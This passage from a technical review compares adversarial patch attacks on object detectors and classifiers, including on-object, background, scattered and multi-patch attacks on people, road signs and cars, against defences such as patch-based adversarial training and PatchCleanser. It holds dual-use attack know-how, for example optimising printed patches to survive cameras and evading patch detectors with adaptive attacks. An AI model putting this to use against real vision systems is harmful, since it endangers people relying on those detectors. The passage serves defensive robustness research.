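| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |
| Penalty on pixel derivatives | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |
| Objects pasted out of context | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| 1×1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0.0 |
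| Grad-defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |

The detector with 1×1 filters gives the clearest support for the receptive-field explanation. Less of the image could influence each box, and the corner patch had no effect. But accuracy without a patch was 17 points lower, and the drop was largest for large objects. AP fell from 77.0% to 43.0% for sofas and from 87.6% to 54.5% for trains, but only from 75.4% to 66.0% for people. The result also applies only to a patch in the corner, because one right next to the object could still lie within the smaller receptive field.

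Pasting objects out of context reduced the damage to about 5 points, but it also lowered the score without a patch by 11 points. Grad-defense lost less than one point without a patch and scored highest under attack. Patches optimised for individual images did more damage to Grad-defense, lowering its mAP from 75.8% to 61.3%.

Two simpler defences worked only until the attacker took them into account. A network trained to spot patched images was right 98.3% of the time at first, but 5.5% of the time after the attacker optimised the patches to fool it as well. Blurring the image raised the ordinary detector's mAP under attack from 56.2% to 71.5%, but new patches made to account for the blur lowered it to 53.3%.

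### Why adversarial training did not help

Adversarial training left the detector with a lower score under attack than it had with no defence. Saha and colleagues do not say where they put the training patches, but they seem to have made them with the same attack as in the test, so the patches were probably in the same corner. If so, the detector failed against a position it had been trained on, and the result is not evidence that training fails to carry over to new positions.

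With 30-step training, the trained detector's mAP was 6.4 points below the ordinary detector's without a patch and 5.8 points below it under attack. Its lower accuracy on clean images is therefore enough to explain why it did worse than the ordinary detector under attack, but not why the patch still lowered its mAP by 20 points.

The patches used in training may have been too weak. In that case, training with 2,000 attack steps should have worked better than with 30, but the drop grew from 20.0 to 22.5 points. The longer attack also slowed training, however. Making a patch with K steps and then updating the detector takes about K + 1 forward and backward passes, so each update needed about 65 times as much computation with 2,000 steps. After almost six days, the detector's accuracy on clean images was still low, which suggests that it needed more training. The two runs therefore don't show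 whether strong patches and enough updates together would have worked.

Reliance on context is another possible cause. The three defences that reduced this reliance most directly also reduced the damage most, so it is clearly part of the weakness. But a detector might learn to ignore patches in the background while still using the background as context. Saha and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because none of their detectors had both strong training patches and enough training.

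### When training on background patches works

Metzen and colleagues showed that this is possible. They trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector with patches that never touched a light, and they did not limit the detector's use of context.

As with the classifiers, the program improves stored patches instead of starting a long new search each time. This works because each update changes the detector only slightly. One version kept a single patch and improved it by one step each time. Others kept ten patches, which began as either random noise or pieces of real images, and improved the chosen patch by three steps each time.

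Without a patch, all versions had an mAP of 0.41, and recall was 0.47 for the ordinary and single-patch versions and 0.45 for the other two. The table gives the results under attacks of 4,000 steps each.

| Training patches | Lowest recall | mAP, attack starting from noise | mAP, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One patch, one step | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Ten patches from noise, three steps | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
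| Ten patches from real images, three steps | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Even the training that took the least compute prevented most of the missed lights. Preventing false detections required training on a more varied set of patches. The strongest attack on the detector trained with a single patch filtered out fine detail during the search, leaving a smooth pattern. The same detector had looked almost completely robust against an attack that started from noise and didn't use this filter.

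These results make it less likely that weak training patches alone caused Saha and colleagues' failure, since one step per update was enough to protect recall. But the traffic-light task was easier in some ways. It had four classes instead of 20, the patch covered 0.45% of the image instead of 5.8%, and the ordinary detector lost only 0.10 of its recall, which left less damage to prevent. How the patches change during training may also matter. Metzen and colleagues reused universal patches across many training images, and the test patches were also universal. Saha and colleagues do not say whether their training patches were universal or specific to each image.

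Neither team tested background patches against a detector trained with patches on the objects, which is how Li and colleagues train in PBCAT. The traffic-light detector became robust to background patches after training on thousands of them. A detector trained only with patches inside bounding boxes encounters few background patches, and its predictions can still depend on the whole image.

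## Detectors trained with patches inside the object's box

Detectors trained with patches on the objects keep some of their protection when an attacker puts two patches on the same object, at least if it is a road sign. How well they resist a patch in the background is mostly unknown, because researchers usually test them with patches placed as they were in training.

### Where the training patches go

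In PBCAT, Li and colleagues draw the centre of each patch from a bell-shaped distribution around the middle of the object's box. They randomize the position because the detector could learn to predict the box from a patch in a fixed position instead of from the object. Random placement only partly prevents this, because the patch's side is still a fixed fraction of the box's diagonal.

A patch inside the box can also miss the object, because boxes are rectangles and can contain a lot of background, as they do around a person with outstretched arms. This training therefore includes some patches right next to the object, though probably not many in PBCAT, which most often places patches near the centre.

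Off-object patches come more often from neighbouring objects. Each box in PBCAT has a 50% chance of carrying a patch. If four people stand apart in a photograph, the chance that a given person has no patch while at least one of the others does is ½ × (1 − ⅛), or about 44%. For a person alone in the photograph, the chance is zero. Bayer and colleagues add their patches before joining several photographs into one training picture, so a patch from one photograph can end up beside a person from another.

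Every training patch is inside an object's box, never on an empty wall, so the detector could lower its loss by treating the patch as a sign that an object is there. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many people in the training images carry patches, the detector may treat the patch as an essential part of a person and detect people who aren't there. This association would help the detector find a person wearing a patch, but it would also make false detections more likely when the patch is on a wall.

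### How PBCAT makes a training image

For a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high that is due to get a patch, the program goes through these steps:

1. It places a square with side s = λ√(w² + h²), where w and h are the width and height of the box and λ is √2/5, or about 0.28. Here the side is 63 pixels, and the square has a fifth of the area of the box.
2. It cuts the square into an 8×8 grid of sub-patches, each about 8 pixels wide.
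3. It computes the gradient of the detector's loss, which measures how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. It averages the size of the gradient over each sub-patch and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages. The remaining pattern covers a tenth of the box.
4. It adds the pattern to the original pixels, changing each colour value by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range.
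5. It adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each value by at most 4/255.

PBCAT's fourth step leaves the object visible through the patch, whereas in the usual patch formula the attacker's pixels replace the original ones.

PBCAT is designed to need little computation. One pass through the network gives the gradients for updating both the detector and the perturbations, and the program repeats this eight times on each batch of images. By Li and colleagues' formula, adapting Rao and colleagues' older full location search from classifiers to detectors would take 125 passes for each object, or 875 for an image with seven objects, while PBCAT needs one however many objects there are. Training a Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise alone.

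The drawback of these savings is that each training patch gets only one small improvement before the detector changes. The detector also starts from a network that other researchers had trained against faint noise on ImageNet, which Li and colleagues consider necessary for success. Some of the robustness may therefore come from this earlier training.

### Results on people

The main tests use three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch puts a square patch on the person. AdvTexture covers most of the person's clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT covers most of it with a pattern that looks like camouflage. Li and colleagues tested AdvPatch on photographs from the Inria Person dataset. For the clothing attacks, they rendered a 3D figure into 130 background photographs. All the attacks are adaptive, meaning they were optimised against each defended detector. The table gives AP50 in per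 cent for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One square, no noise | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise over the whole image, no patch | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| One square and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Half of the sub-patches, chosen at random | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Full PBCAT, sub-patches chosen by gradient | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

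Two of the ablation tables, which compare versions of the method with parts removed or changed, list 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method under AdvTexture, but the ranking is the same with either number. The noise-only detector comes from an earlier project whose training recipe PBCAT largely follows, so comparisons with that row are approximate.

Without an attack, the full method slightly lowered AP50 on the Inria photographs, from 96.2% for the ordinary detector to 95.4%, and raised it on the rendered scenes, from 86.4% to 92.5%.

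Surprisingly, the detector trained on one square without noise did slightly worse than the ordinary detector under AdvPatch, the attack most like its training. Patch training protected classifiers much better in the experiments by Rao and Wu and their colleagues. The detector probably gained no protection because its training patches were too weak. They could shift each colour by only a quarter of the range, while AdvPatch can use any colours. This result is therefore poor evidence that single-patch training fails in general.

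Adding the square to noise training seems to help against AdvPatch, raising AP50 from 56.1% to 72.8%. But the detector trained on both did worse than the noise-only detector against the two clothing attacks. Training on a small square may have made it too specialised in small squares.

The clothing attacks also test robustness to large patches more than to scattered ones, because the pattern is continuous and covers most of the person. A detector that withstands a patterned coat could still fail against four separate stickers.

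The benefit of PBCAT varies with the detector and the attack. Under AdvPatch, AP50 rose from 2.4% to 56.3% on DN-DETR, a transformer detector, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% on FCOS, a single-stage detector. Under AdvTexture, FCOS improved from zero to 55.1%, while DN-DETR reached only 16.8%. Both detectors were trained with weaker patches, limited to 32/255.

### Do scattered training patches explain the gain?

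PBCAT trains on pieces of a patch and does well against attacks with other shapes, but the scattering of its training patches is unlikely to be the main reason. The run with randomly chosen sub-patches also trained on patches with missing pieces, yet it did worse than the undivided square with noise under AdvPatch (59.0% against 72.8%) and AdvTexture (14.2% against 24.9%). It did better only under AdvCaT (47.0% against 19.5%).

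Choosing the sub-patches by gradient instead of at random added 19 points under AdvPatch, 46 under AdvTexture and 9 under AdvCaT. Most of the gain over the undivided square therefore seems to come from placing the perturbation where the detector is weak, except possibly under AdvCaT, where dividing the patch may also have helped.

The pieces also aren't very scattered, since they all lie within one square and many touch. If the program keeps 32 of the 64 sub-patches at random, a piece away from the edge has only a 6% chance of losing all four direct neighbours. The result looks more like a square with holes than a set of separate stickers. Choosing by gradient may make the pieces more or less clustered than this, depending on where the large gradients are.

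The ablation changes several things at once. Dropping half of the sub-patches divides the pattern, but it also halves the pattern's area if the undivided square had the same side length. Choosing the sub-patches by gradient makes the remaining pixels more damaging and changes which parts of the object they cover. Separating these effects would require testing a solid patch with half the area, placed where the gradients are largest, and the same number of gradient-chosen pieces spread over the whole box.

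Other runs varied the number of sub-patches and the share that the program kept:

| Sub-patches | Share kept | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 64 | 30% | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 50% | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| 64 | 70% | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| Every pixel separate | 50% | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |

Under AdvTexture, AP50 rose from 50.8% to 60.2% as the square was cut into smaller pieces, then fell to 20.4% when each pixel was its own piece. Under AdvCaT, it kept rising. If scatter made the detector robust, finer cutting should have helped steadily in both cases. The scores also jump by as much as 41 points when the share kept goes from 50% to 70%. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance, and I would not read much into differences of a few points.

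Making the training patch larger did not solve the problem either. With 16 sub-patches, making the square's side 1.5 times the usual length raised AP50 under AdvPatch slightly, from 78.3% to 80.4%, but doubling it lowered AP50 to 63.4%. Under AdvTexture, doubling the side lowered AP50 from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. If so, a defender can't prepare for several patches just by training with one patch of their combined area.

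### Two patches on one road sign

In *REAP*, Hingun, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked patch-trained detectors with two patches on the same object. They used 14,651 road signs in street photographs and adjusted the patch to the angle and lighting of each sign. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, the single-stage YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO. In training, each sign got its own patch at a random location. A five-step attack produced this patch, starting from the one saved in the previous epoch.

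For the test, they made one attack pattern per class of sign, using 50 photographs and 1,000 optimisation steps against the detector under attack. An attack succeeds if the detector misses or misclassifies a sign that it recognised without a patch. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over 11 classes based on shape and size.

| Patches on the sign, in inches | Faster R-CNN, ordinary | Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | YOLOF, ordinary | YOLOF, patch-trained | DINO, ordinary | DINO, patch-trained |
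|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10×10 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 38.9 | 12.7 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| One 10×20 | 56.1 | 23.5 | 52.8 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 0.1 |
| Two 10×20 | 82.0 | 53.6 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 4.3 |

Patch training clearly helped against two patches. The patch-trained Faster R-CNN was about as vulnerable to two patches as the ordinary one was to a single patch of the same size. But two patches still defeated the patch-trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on more than half of the signs.

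The second patch also doubles the total area, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the number of patches. The step from the small patch to the medium one allows a rough comparison, because it adds area without adding a patch. For the trained Faster R-CNN, that extra 100 square inches raised the success rate by 18 points. Adding a second patch, with another 200 square inches, raised it by 30 points, or 15 per 100 square inches. For the trained YOLOF, the corresponding figures are 22 and 15. These results show no sign of a sudden failure when a second patch appears. Testing one 20×20 patch would have separated the effect of patch count from that of area, since it has the same area as the two 10×20 patches.

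Two patches this large also hide much of the sign. The most common class is a circle that Hingun and colleagues treat as 750 mm across, and two 10×20-inch patches cover 58% of it. Plain stickers would probably cause some of the same failures. In another test, a patch large enough to hide the whole of every sign unsurprisingly defeated the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF on 99% of signs.

In a version of the benchmark with 100 classes, the attacker had only five photographs per class. Two patches made the trained Faster R-CNN miss 13.9% of signs, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary version. Training helped YOLOF much less, reducing the share of missed signs from 72.8% to 57.7%. Going from one 10×20 patch to two raised that share by about 30 percentage points for both versions of YOLOF. Training had helped it mainly against the single patch, although the change in patch area makes this hard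 to interpret.

A stronger attacker would probably succeed more often. When Hingun and colleagues optimised the small patch separately for each sign, its success rate against the trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. They did not run this attack with two patches, but they did test two patches on synthetic signs, where the attacker optimises and tests on the same clean drawing of a sign. Those attacks succeeded 98.8% of the time against the trained Faster R-CNN and 52.7% against the trained DINO. Real signs vary in lighting and appearance, so the synthetic figures overstate the practical danger. Still, they show that two patches can defeat a patch-trained detector when the attacker knows almost exactly what the sign will look like.

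Hingun and colleagues do not give the size of the training patches, which would help explain the results. If the training patches were 10×10 inches, even the single 10×20-inch patch was larger than any the detectors had trained on.

### When a patch makes an object easier to find

The trained DINO did better with patches than without. In the 100-class version, it missed 9.4% of unpatched signs, 1.8% of signs with a small patch and 3.6% with two large ones. Its mAP rose from 74.2% without a patch to 80.6% with the small one. Hingun and colleagues suggest that the detector overfitted to some of the adversarial patches.

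The detector may have overfitted by learning to treat a patch as evidence of an object, which is what worried Bayer and colleagues. The attacks on individual signs fit this explanation. In the 11-class version, the trained DINO's mAP was 65.7% without a patch, 75.1% with a patch made for the whole class and 63.7% with patches made for individual signs. The benefit disappeared when the pattern was harder to recognise. If this is what happened, some of DINO's apparent robustness to two patches comes from seeing them on a sign and might not carry over to patches elsewhere.

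Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, got a similar result with YOLOv5. Their method makes many different patches quickly by optimising each one on a small random sample of images. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method needed 49 hours for one. For training, they attached 50 such patches at random to COCO photographs and left half of the images clean.

| Detector and test patches | Objects missed | mAP |
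|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarial patches | 62.1% | 0.263 |
| Trained, same patches as in training | 16.2% | 0.755 |
| Trained, new patches made against it | 58.8% | 0.300 |

The trained detector scored far higher with the training patches than on clean images, where its mAP was only 0.468. With patches of random noise, it scored about 0.75. A patch that covers part of the picture should not make detection easier. The test may have reused training images, or the patches may have revealed where the objects were. Either way, the 16.2% is weak evidence about robustness.

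The new patches are a better test, and they removed nearly all of the benefit of training on 50 patch designs, even though the attack was of the same kind. Lee and colleagues did not vary the number of patches or compare positions, but it would be surprising if this detector resisted scattered patches when it could barely resist a single new one.

Training on many patch designs is also different from putting many patches on one object. Bayer and colleagues trained some detectors on a single design and others on up to three new designs per round, sometimes keeping all earlier designs. More variety generally helped, but each person still carried at most one patch. Training this way may teach the detector to handle new patterns without teaching it to handle two patches at once.

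### Patches away from the box

In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse let the training patch lie anywhere in the image. It covers 5% to 25% of the image and may be rotated by up to 20 degrees. They alternate between training the detector and training a second network that generates the patches. The patches are meant to make the detector report an object where the patch is, such as a person who isn't there.

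This placement makes background patches a normal part of training, but the detectors still did badly against new ones. Faster R-CNN's mAP under attack was 3.9% before training. After training, it was 33.1% against patches made for the original detector and 5.6% against patches made for the trained one. A patch of random noise gave 36.4%, so the training removed almost all of the old patches' effect. The largest gain against new patches was from 4.4% to 14.9%, for a Mask R-CNN with a larger network. Gittings and colleagues think the generator did not produce enough different attacks.

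Training on patches in a wide range of positions is therefore not enough when the patches are too limited in other ways. Metzen and colleagues had more success with background patches in their traffic-light detector, though their patches were much smaller. Adversarial training on corner patches gave Saha and colleagues' detector no protection.

Bayer and colleagues come closest to testing whether training with patches inside the boxes carries over to patches in the background. In their evaluation, each person has a 50% chance of carrying a patch at the centre of the box, and the same patch also has a 50% chance of appearing at random positions in the image. The randomly placed patches are meant to distract the detector and penalise overfitting. But the results combine both kinds of patch in a single AP score, so a drop could come from people hidden by the patches they carry, people hidden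 by a patch elsewhere, or false detections on a wall.

In the simplest version, with one new patch design per round, AP was on average 0.10 lower with the adversarial patterns than with grey squares in the same places. This average covers every combination of detector and patch, including the untrained detector. A separate score for the trained detectors on images with only background patches would be more informative.

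The attacks in PBCAT's main experiments and appendix all put the pattern on the object. One of the appendix attacks, PGDPatch, puts a patch in every box at the same time, so a crowded photograph contains many patches, most of them off-object for any given person. On COCO, AP50 under this attack was 18.4% for the ordinary detector, 30.7% after training on faint noise and 37.8% after PBCAT. But each person also has a patch of their own, and the detector was trained on similar arrangements, so these scores can't show what effect the neighbours' patches have.

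In two other appendix tests, PBCAT raised AP50 under attack from 31.7% to 90.9% and from 54.4% to 86.3%. These are large improvements, but the patches were made for the ordinary detector, not the one trained with PBCAT, and they were again on people.

Li and colleagues do give a reason to expect some protection against patches in the background. A future attack could put its pattern anywhere, and the faint noise puts some adversarial change in every part of the training image. However, the noise changes each colour by less than 2% of its range, while a printed patch can change it completely, and the stronger training patches stay inside the boxes. The noise could make the detector less sensitive to distant pixels in general, or it could protect the detector only against small changes.

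One could test this by attacking a PBCAT-trained detector with background patches, including in pictures with no people. Those pictures would show whether the detector has learned to classify a patch as a person.

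## Printed trials and what benchmark collections contain

Patches in several pieces and patches in the background can also fool a model through a real camera. Lee and Kolter, He and colleagues, and two other teams tested such attacks physically, but the models they attacked had no patch training. Their results therefore don't show that the attacks defeat single-patch training. Two recent benchmarks add little evidence on this question, because neither includes a detector trained to recognise objects despite a patch.

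### Pasting a scattered patch onto a sign

He et al. chose two photographs from ImageNet's street sign category, printed them on photographic paper and pasted them on a wall. They ran the DorPatch attack on each digital photograph, printed the resulting patch, cut out its pieces and stuck them onto the print. The patch budget was 12% of the image, enough for about 120 of DorPatch's usual pixel groups.

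Printing and filming change how a patch looks, so the pieces were optimised under simulated distortions, including changes of up to 20% in brightness, contrast and saturation, rotations of up to 5°, and some blur. The listed distortions don't include shifts of one piece relative to another, so the attack probably needed fairly careful pasting.

They filmed the prints with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30° and in several kinds of light, and used 1,000 video frames for each test. For comparison, they printed a patch made with IAP, an attack that puts one inconspicuous square on the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without a defence and with PatchCleanser using masks of three sizes.

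| Attack | No defence | Masks for a 3% patch | Masks for a 6% patch | Masks for a 12% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IAP, one square | 16.0 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 66.4 |
| DorPatch, scattered | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The scattered patch got past PatchCleanser almost every time, as it had in the digital tests, while the single square mostly failed. The smallest masks worked best against the square, even though no single one could hide all of it. PatchCleanser's sizing rule makes these masks 69 pixels wide, and a square covering 12% of a 224×224 image is about 78 pixels wide. Hiding part of the square was evidently enough. The largest masks may have done worse because they also hide more of the sign.

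It is hard to credit DorPatch's success to scattering alone, because DorPatch is designed to work when partly covered and IAP is not. IAP was also the weaker attack even without a defence, leaving 16% of the frames correctly classified.

The 1,000 frames also come from only two prints, and frames from the same video tend to look alike. The targets were flat photographs, and each patch was made for one particular photograph. An attacker targeting a real sign would face a changing background and a wider range of distances. The trial shows that a scattered patch can still work after being printed, cut out and filmed, but not how often it would work on other signs.

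The classifier was an ImageNet model from the PatchCleanser team that had not been trained against adversarial patches. He and colleagues attacked a rectangle-trained model only digitally, on CIFAR10, so they did not test whether printed pieces would defeat such a model.

### How far a background patch reaches

Lee and Kolter printed their background patch on ordinary paper and showed it under natural light to a webcam feeding YOLOv3, which had been trained on COCO as usual, without patches. They show pictures of the results but give no success rate. The patch had less effect on distant objects. At the side of the view, it had to be larger to hide them, and it could not hide objects that the detector was sufficiently confident about. It hid moving objects as long as the patch stayed still.

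Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured some of these limits. They used Lee and Kolter's method to make a patch for YOLOv3, again without patch training, and tested it on one indoor scene containing a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch was usually a quarter as wide as the image and did not overlap the objects.

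To measure the effect of distance, they digitally pasted the patch at many positions in the picture and recorded the detector's confidence in the tennis racket. The patch stopped working when the gap between its edge and the racket's bounding box reached about 400 pixels. Their main camera records images 1,280 pixels wide, so if they measured the gap at that resolution, it was nearly a third of the picture's width. They also moved the printed patch and found that it worked better close to the objects, but they did not measure its maximum working distance.

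The 400 pixels are not a general safety distance because, as Schack and colleagues note, the range depends on the patch size, the scene resolution and the object. The racket was hard to hide and often needed a larger or closer patch, so the same patch might reach other objects from farther away. They suspect this is due to the make-up of COCO, which contains about 5,000 tennis rackets but about 25,000 bottles and as many cups. The detector's confidence may also be a reason. In a related test with YOLOv5, the racket had the highest confidence of all the objects, 0.92, which would fit Lee and Kolter's observation that confident detections are harder to suppress.

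The printed patch still worked when rotated by up to 40° around the x or y axis, but not when rotated by more than 20° around the z axis, which conventionally points at the camera. Lee and Kolter's own recipe uses rotations of at most 10° around the z axis during optimisation. An attacker might therefore extend the limit by optimising for larger rotations, though this might weaken the patch.

With the camera's exposure fixed, dimmer light made little difference to how well the printed patch worked, but when the light was bright enough to overexpose the image, the detector scored as well as it did with no patch. Digital brightness changes did not reproduce this effect, and the patch worked over the whole range.

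Coloured light produced a similar mismatch. The printed patch failed under part of the blue and violet range, but changing the hue digitally weakened it only slightly. In one example, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under real coloured light and 0.14 on a digital image recoloured to match it as closely as possible, so the digital test considerably overstated the patch's effect.

These results come from a single static scene, so the exact limits may differ elsewhere. They suggest testing patch-trained detectors by moving the same kind of patch away from an object in steps and comparing the distances at which an ordinary detector and a patch-trained one recover. The attacker would need to make a new patch for each detector. If single-patch training protects against background patches at all, the patch-trained detector should recover at a shorter distance.

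### Patches on two sides of a car

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to the back and left side of a parked car because a passing camera sees different sides in turn. The screens let them change the patches as the camera moved. The experiment tested multiple patches, but none were printed or placed off the car. The detector was YOLOv2 with ordinary COCO training.

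They filmed the car in an underground car park from a distance of four metres. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector did not report a car. The next table gives success rates in per cent for patches that stayed the same throughout the video. Each of the three versions of the attack lowers a different score: the probability that a box contains any object, the probability that it contains a car, or the product of the two.

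| Score the attack lowers | One screen, on the back | Two screens, back and left side |
|---|---|---|
| Any object | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| Car | 37.0 | 62.4 |
| Product of the two | 43.4 | 74.0 |

The second screen helped a lot in two of the three versions. Because it also added patch area and faced parts of the camera's route from which the first screen was hard to see, the improvement does not show that two small patches work better than one large patch. Still, it gives a practical reason to use several patches on a large object, since no single flat patch faces every viewpoint.

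A defender would also have to account for the number of visible patches changing with the camera's position. One patch is visible from directly behind the car, but two are visible at an angle from the rear corner. In some frames, a detector trained with one patch per object would therefore encounter more patches on the car than it did in training. Hoory and colleagues did not test such a detector.

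Changing the patches during the video gave mixed results. Over a quarter circle around the car, a combination of fixed and changing patches succeeded in 80% of frames. From the left side alone, one fixed design succeeded in 90% of frames, but switching between two designs succeeded in only 12%. The number of designs is not the number of patches visible at once, because the designs were shown one after another.

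Some of the successes were also fairly harmless, because the detector called the car a bus or a truck. Hoory and colleagues made another set of patches to prevent this and counted a frame as a success only if the detector reported no car, bus or truck. These patches succeeded in 72% of frames over the same quarter circle.

### Where the benchmarks put their patches

Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 94,000 images to compare 11 defences for person detectors. It contains 94 patch designs, made with 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Almost all the designs are for hiding people. In the images with these designs, they attach the patch to every labelled person, so each person has one patch and, in a group photograph, other people's patches nearby.

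The other kind of patch makes a detector report a person who isn't there. Zheng and colleagues put these patches, which are 30 to 80 pixels on a side, at random positions in pictures without people. At most two of the 94 designs are of this kind. If every design appears in the same number of images, these patches appear in no more than about 2,000 of the 94,000 images.

The collection does not contain the arrangement that matters most for off-object attacks, an unpatched person with a patch somewhere in the background. Every person in it carries a patch, and no people appear when the patch is in the background.

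One experiment does vary the number of patches. Zheng and colleagues used T-SEA, an attack that hides people, with one, two or three patches. These are some of the AP50 scores for people, in per cent:

| Defence | YOLOv3, 1 patch | YOLOv3, 2 | YOLOv3, 3 | Faster R-CNN, 1 patch | Faster R-CNN, 2 | Faster R-CNN, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
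| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | – | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |

SAC, PAD and NutNet try to find the patch and cover it. SAC uses a network trained to mark patch pixels. PAD needs no training and looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings. NutNet reconstructs each part of the image with a network trained only on clean images, and treats the parts it reconstructs badly as patches. ObjectSeeker is a certified defence that masks parts of the image without first looking for a patch.

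Going from one patch to three lowered NutNet's score only modestly, by 5.3 points on YOLOv3 and 4.7 on Faster R-CNN. The undefended detectors lost 5.1 and 7.2 points, so the extra patches don't seem to have been a particular problem for the defence. ObjectSeeker lost less than half a point with two patches instead of one, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, and there is no result for three.

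This is encouraging, but the test was probably easy. The description gives neither the positions nor the sizes of the extra patches, so the effect of their number is again hard to separate from that of their area. There is also no sign that Zheng and colleagues optimised the patches to work together or to evade the defences. In a separate comparison, adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, but PAD resisted them well.

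None of the 11 defences is a detector trained to recognise objects despite a patch. The closest is Adversarial YOLO, which adds a "patch" class to a detector and uses adversarial training to teach the detector that class. To compare it fairly with the other defences, Zheng and colleagues used it only to locate patches, which they then covered before running the detector under test. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well patch training protects a detector's own predictions.

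Adversarial YOLO also did badly against the patches in empty scenes, where a higher score means that the detector reports more of them as people. It raised the score on five of six detectors, for example from 10.6% to 13.3% on Faster R-CNN, while PAD and NutNet lowered it to zero on all six. Zheng and colleagues explain that Adversarial YOLO mistook the patch for a person, since it can still recognise people as well as patches. Training on patches therefore does not guarantee that a model will recognise one on a wall, although this patch was designed to look like a person to YOLOv2, the detector on which Adversarial YOLO is based.

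The team also filmed 30 printed designs in 540 frames. They varied the distance, angle and lighting, but not the number of patches or their placement.

*PADetBench* (2024) uses the driving simulator CARLA instead of photographs or prints, so it can repeat exactly the same view with different attacks. The benchmark contains 20 attacks, eight on vehicles and 12 on people, with 7,200 images for each, and tests them on 48 detectors. The attack patterns go on the surface of the vehicle or person, and many cover so much of it that counting patches is often not meaningful. All 48 detectors have ordinary COCO training.

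| Benchmark | Patches per object | Patches off the object | Detectors trained to withstand patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | One on each person; up to three patches in one experiment | Other people's patches, and patches in scenes without people | None |
| *PADetBench* | No count given; patterns on the object's surface | None described | None |

In PADetBench, attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people, and some patterns made people easier to detect. Hingun and colleagues suspected overfitting when patches also made objects easier for their patch-trained DINO to detect. The detectors in PADetBench had never trained on patches, so a conspicuous pattern can evidently help a detector for other reasons. This effect alone therefore does not prove that a patch-trained detector has learned to use the patch as a clue.

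The low success rates in PADetBench don't show that the detectors are safe, because the benchmark reuses patterns made for other, often older detectors. An attacker who optimised a new pattern for one of the 48 detectors could succeed more often.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists three attacks that are more suitable. One puts several barely visible patches in the background, one places such patches around objects, and one uses a thin, grid-shaped patch that changes few pixels. Neither benchmark includes any of these. Hingun and colleagues' road-sign benchmark has patch-trained detectors and two patches on one object, but no attack with patches away from the sign.

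### Training on more than one kind of attack

If a model trained on one kind of patch fails against others, training on a wider range might help. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) studied how well models that can spot one patch design spot new ones. These models only decide whether an image contains a patch, so they are not patch-trained classifiers in the usual sense. Kumar and Agarwal applied ten ready-made designs, one at a time, to 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO.

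In each model, a neural network turns the image into a list of features, and a simpler classifier uses them to label the image clean or patched. Kumar and Agarwal trained the classifier on clean images and images with one patch design, then tested it either on new images with the same design or on images with the other nine designs.

With the design used in training, the best combination used VGG16, a convolutional network, and was right on 99.3% of COCO images and 99.0% of ImageNet images. With new designs, the best combination used a vision transformer and was right on 79.9% and 76.9%. If each test had equal numbers of clean and patched images, guessing would be right half the time, so the advantage over guessing fell by more than a third.

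The combination that did best on the training patch was not the best on new patches, so choosing a model by its performance on the training patch would have led to the wrong choice. On COCO, the vision transformer's average accuracy on new patch designs also ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which design it had been trained on.

Every patched image in Kumar and Agarwal's data has a single patch, so a model could do well on all ten designs and still miss a patch split into four pieces.

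Zheng and colleagues tested the benefit of broader training more directly by retraining three patch-finding defences on their own collection. They held out two clothing attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, for testing. The table gives AP50 (%) for people before and after retraining.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
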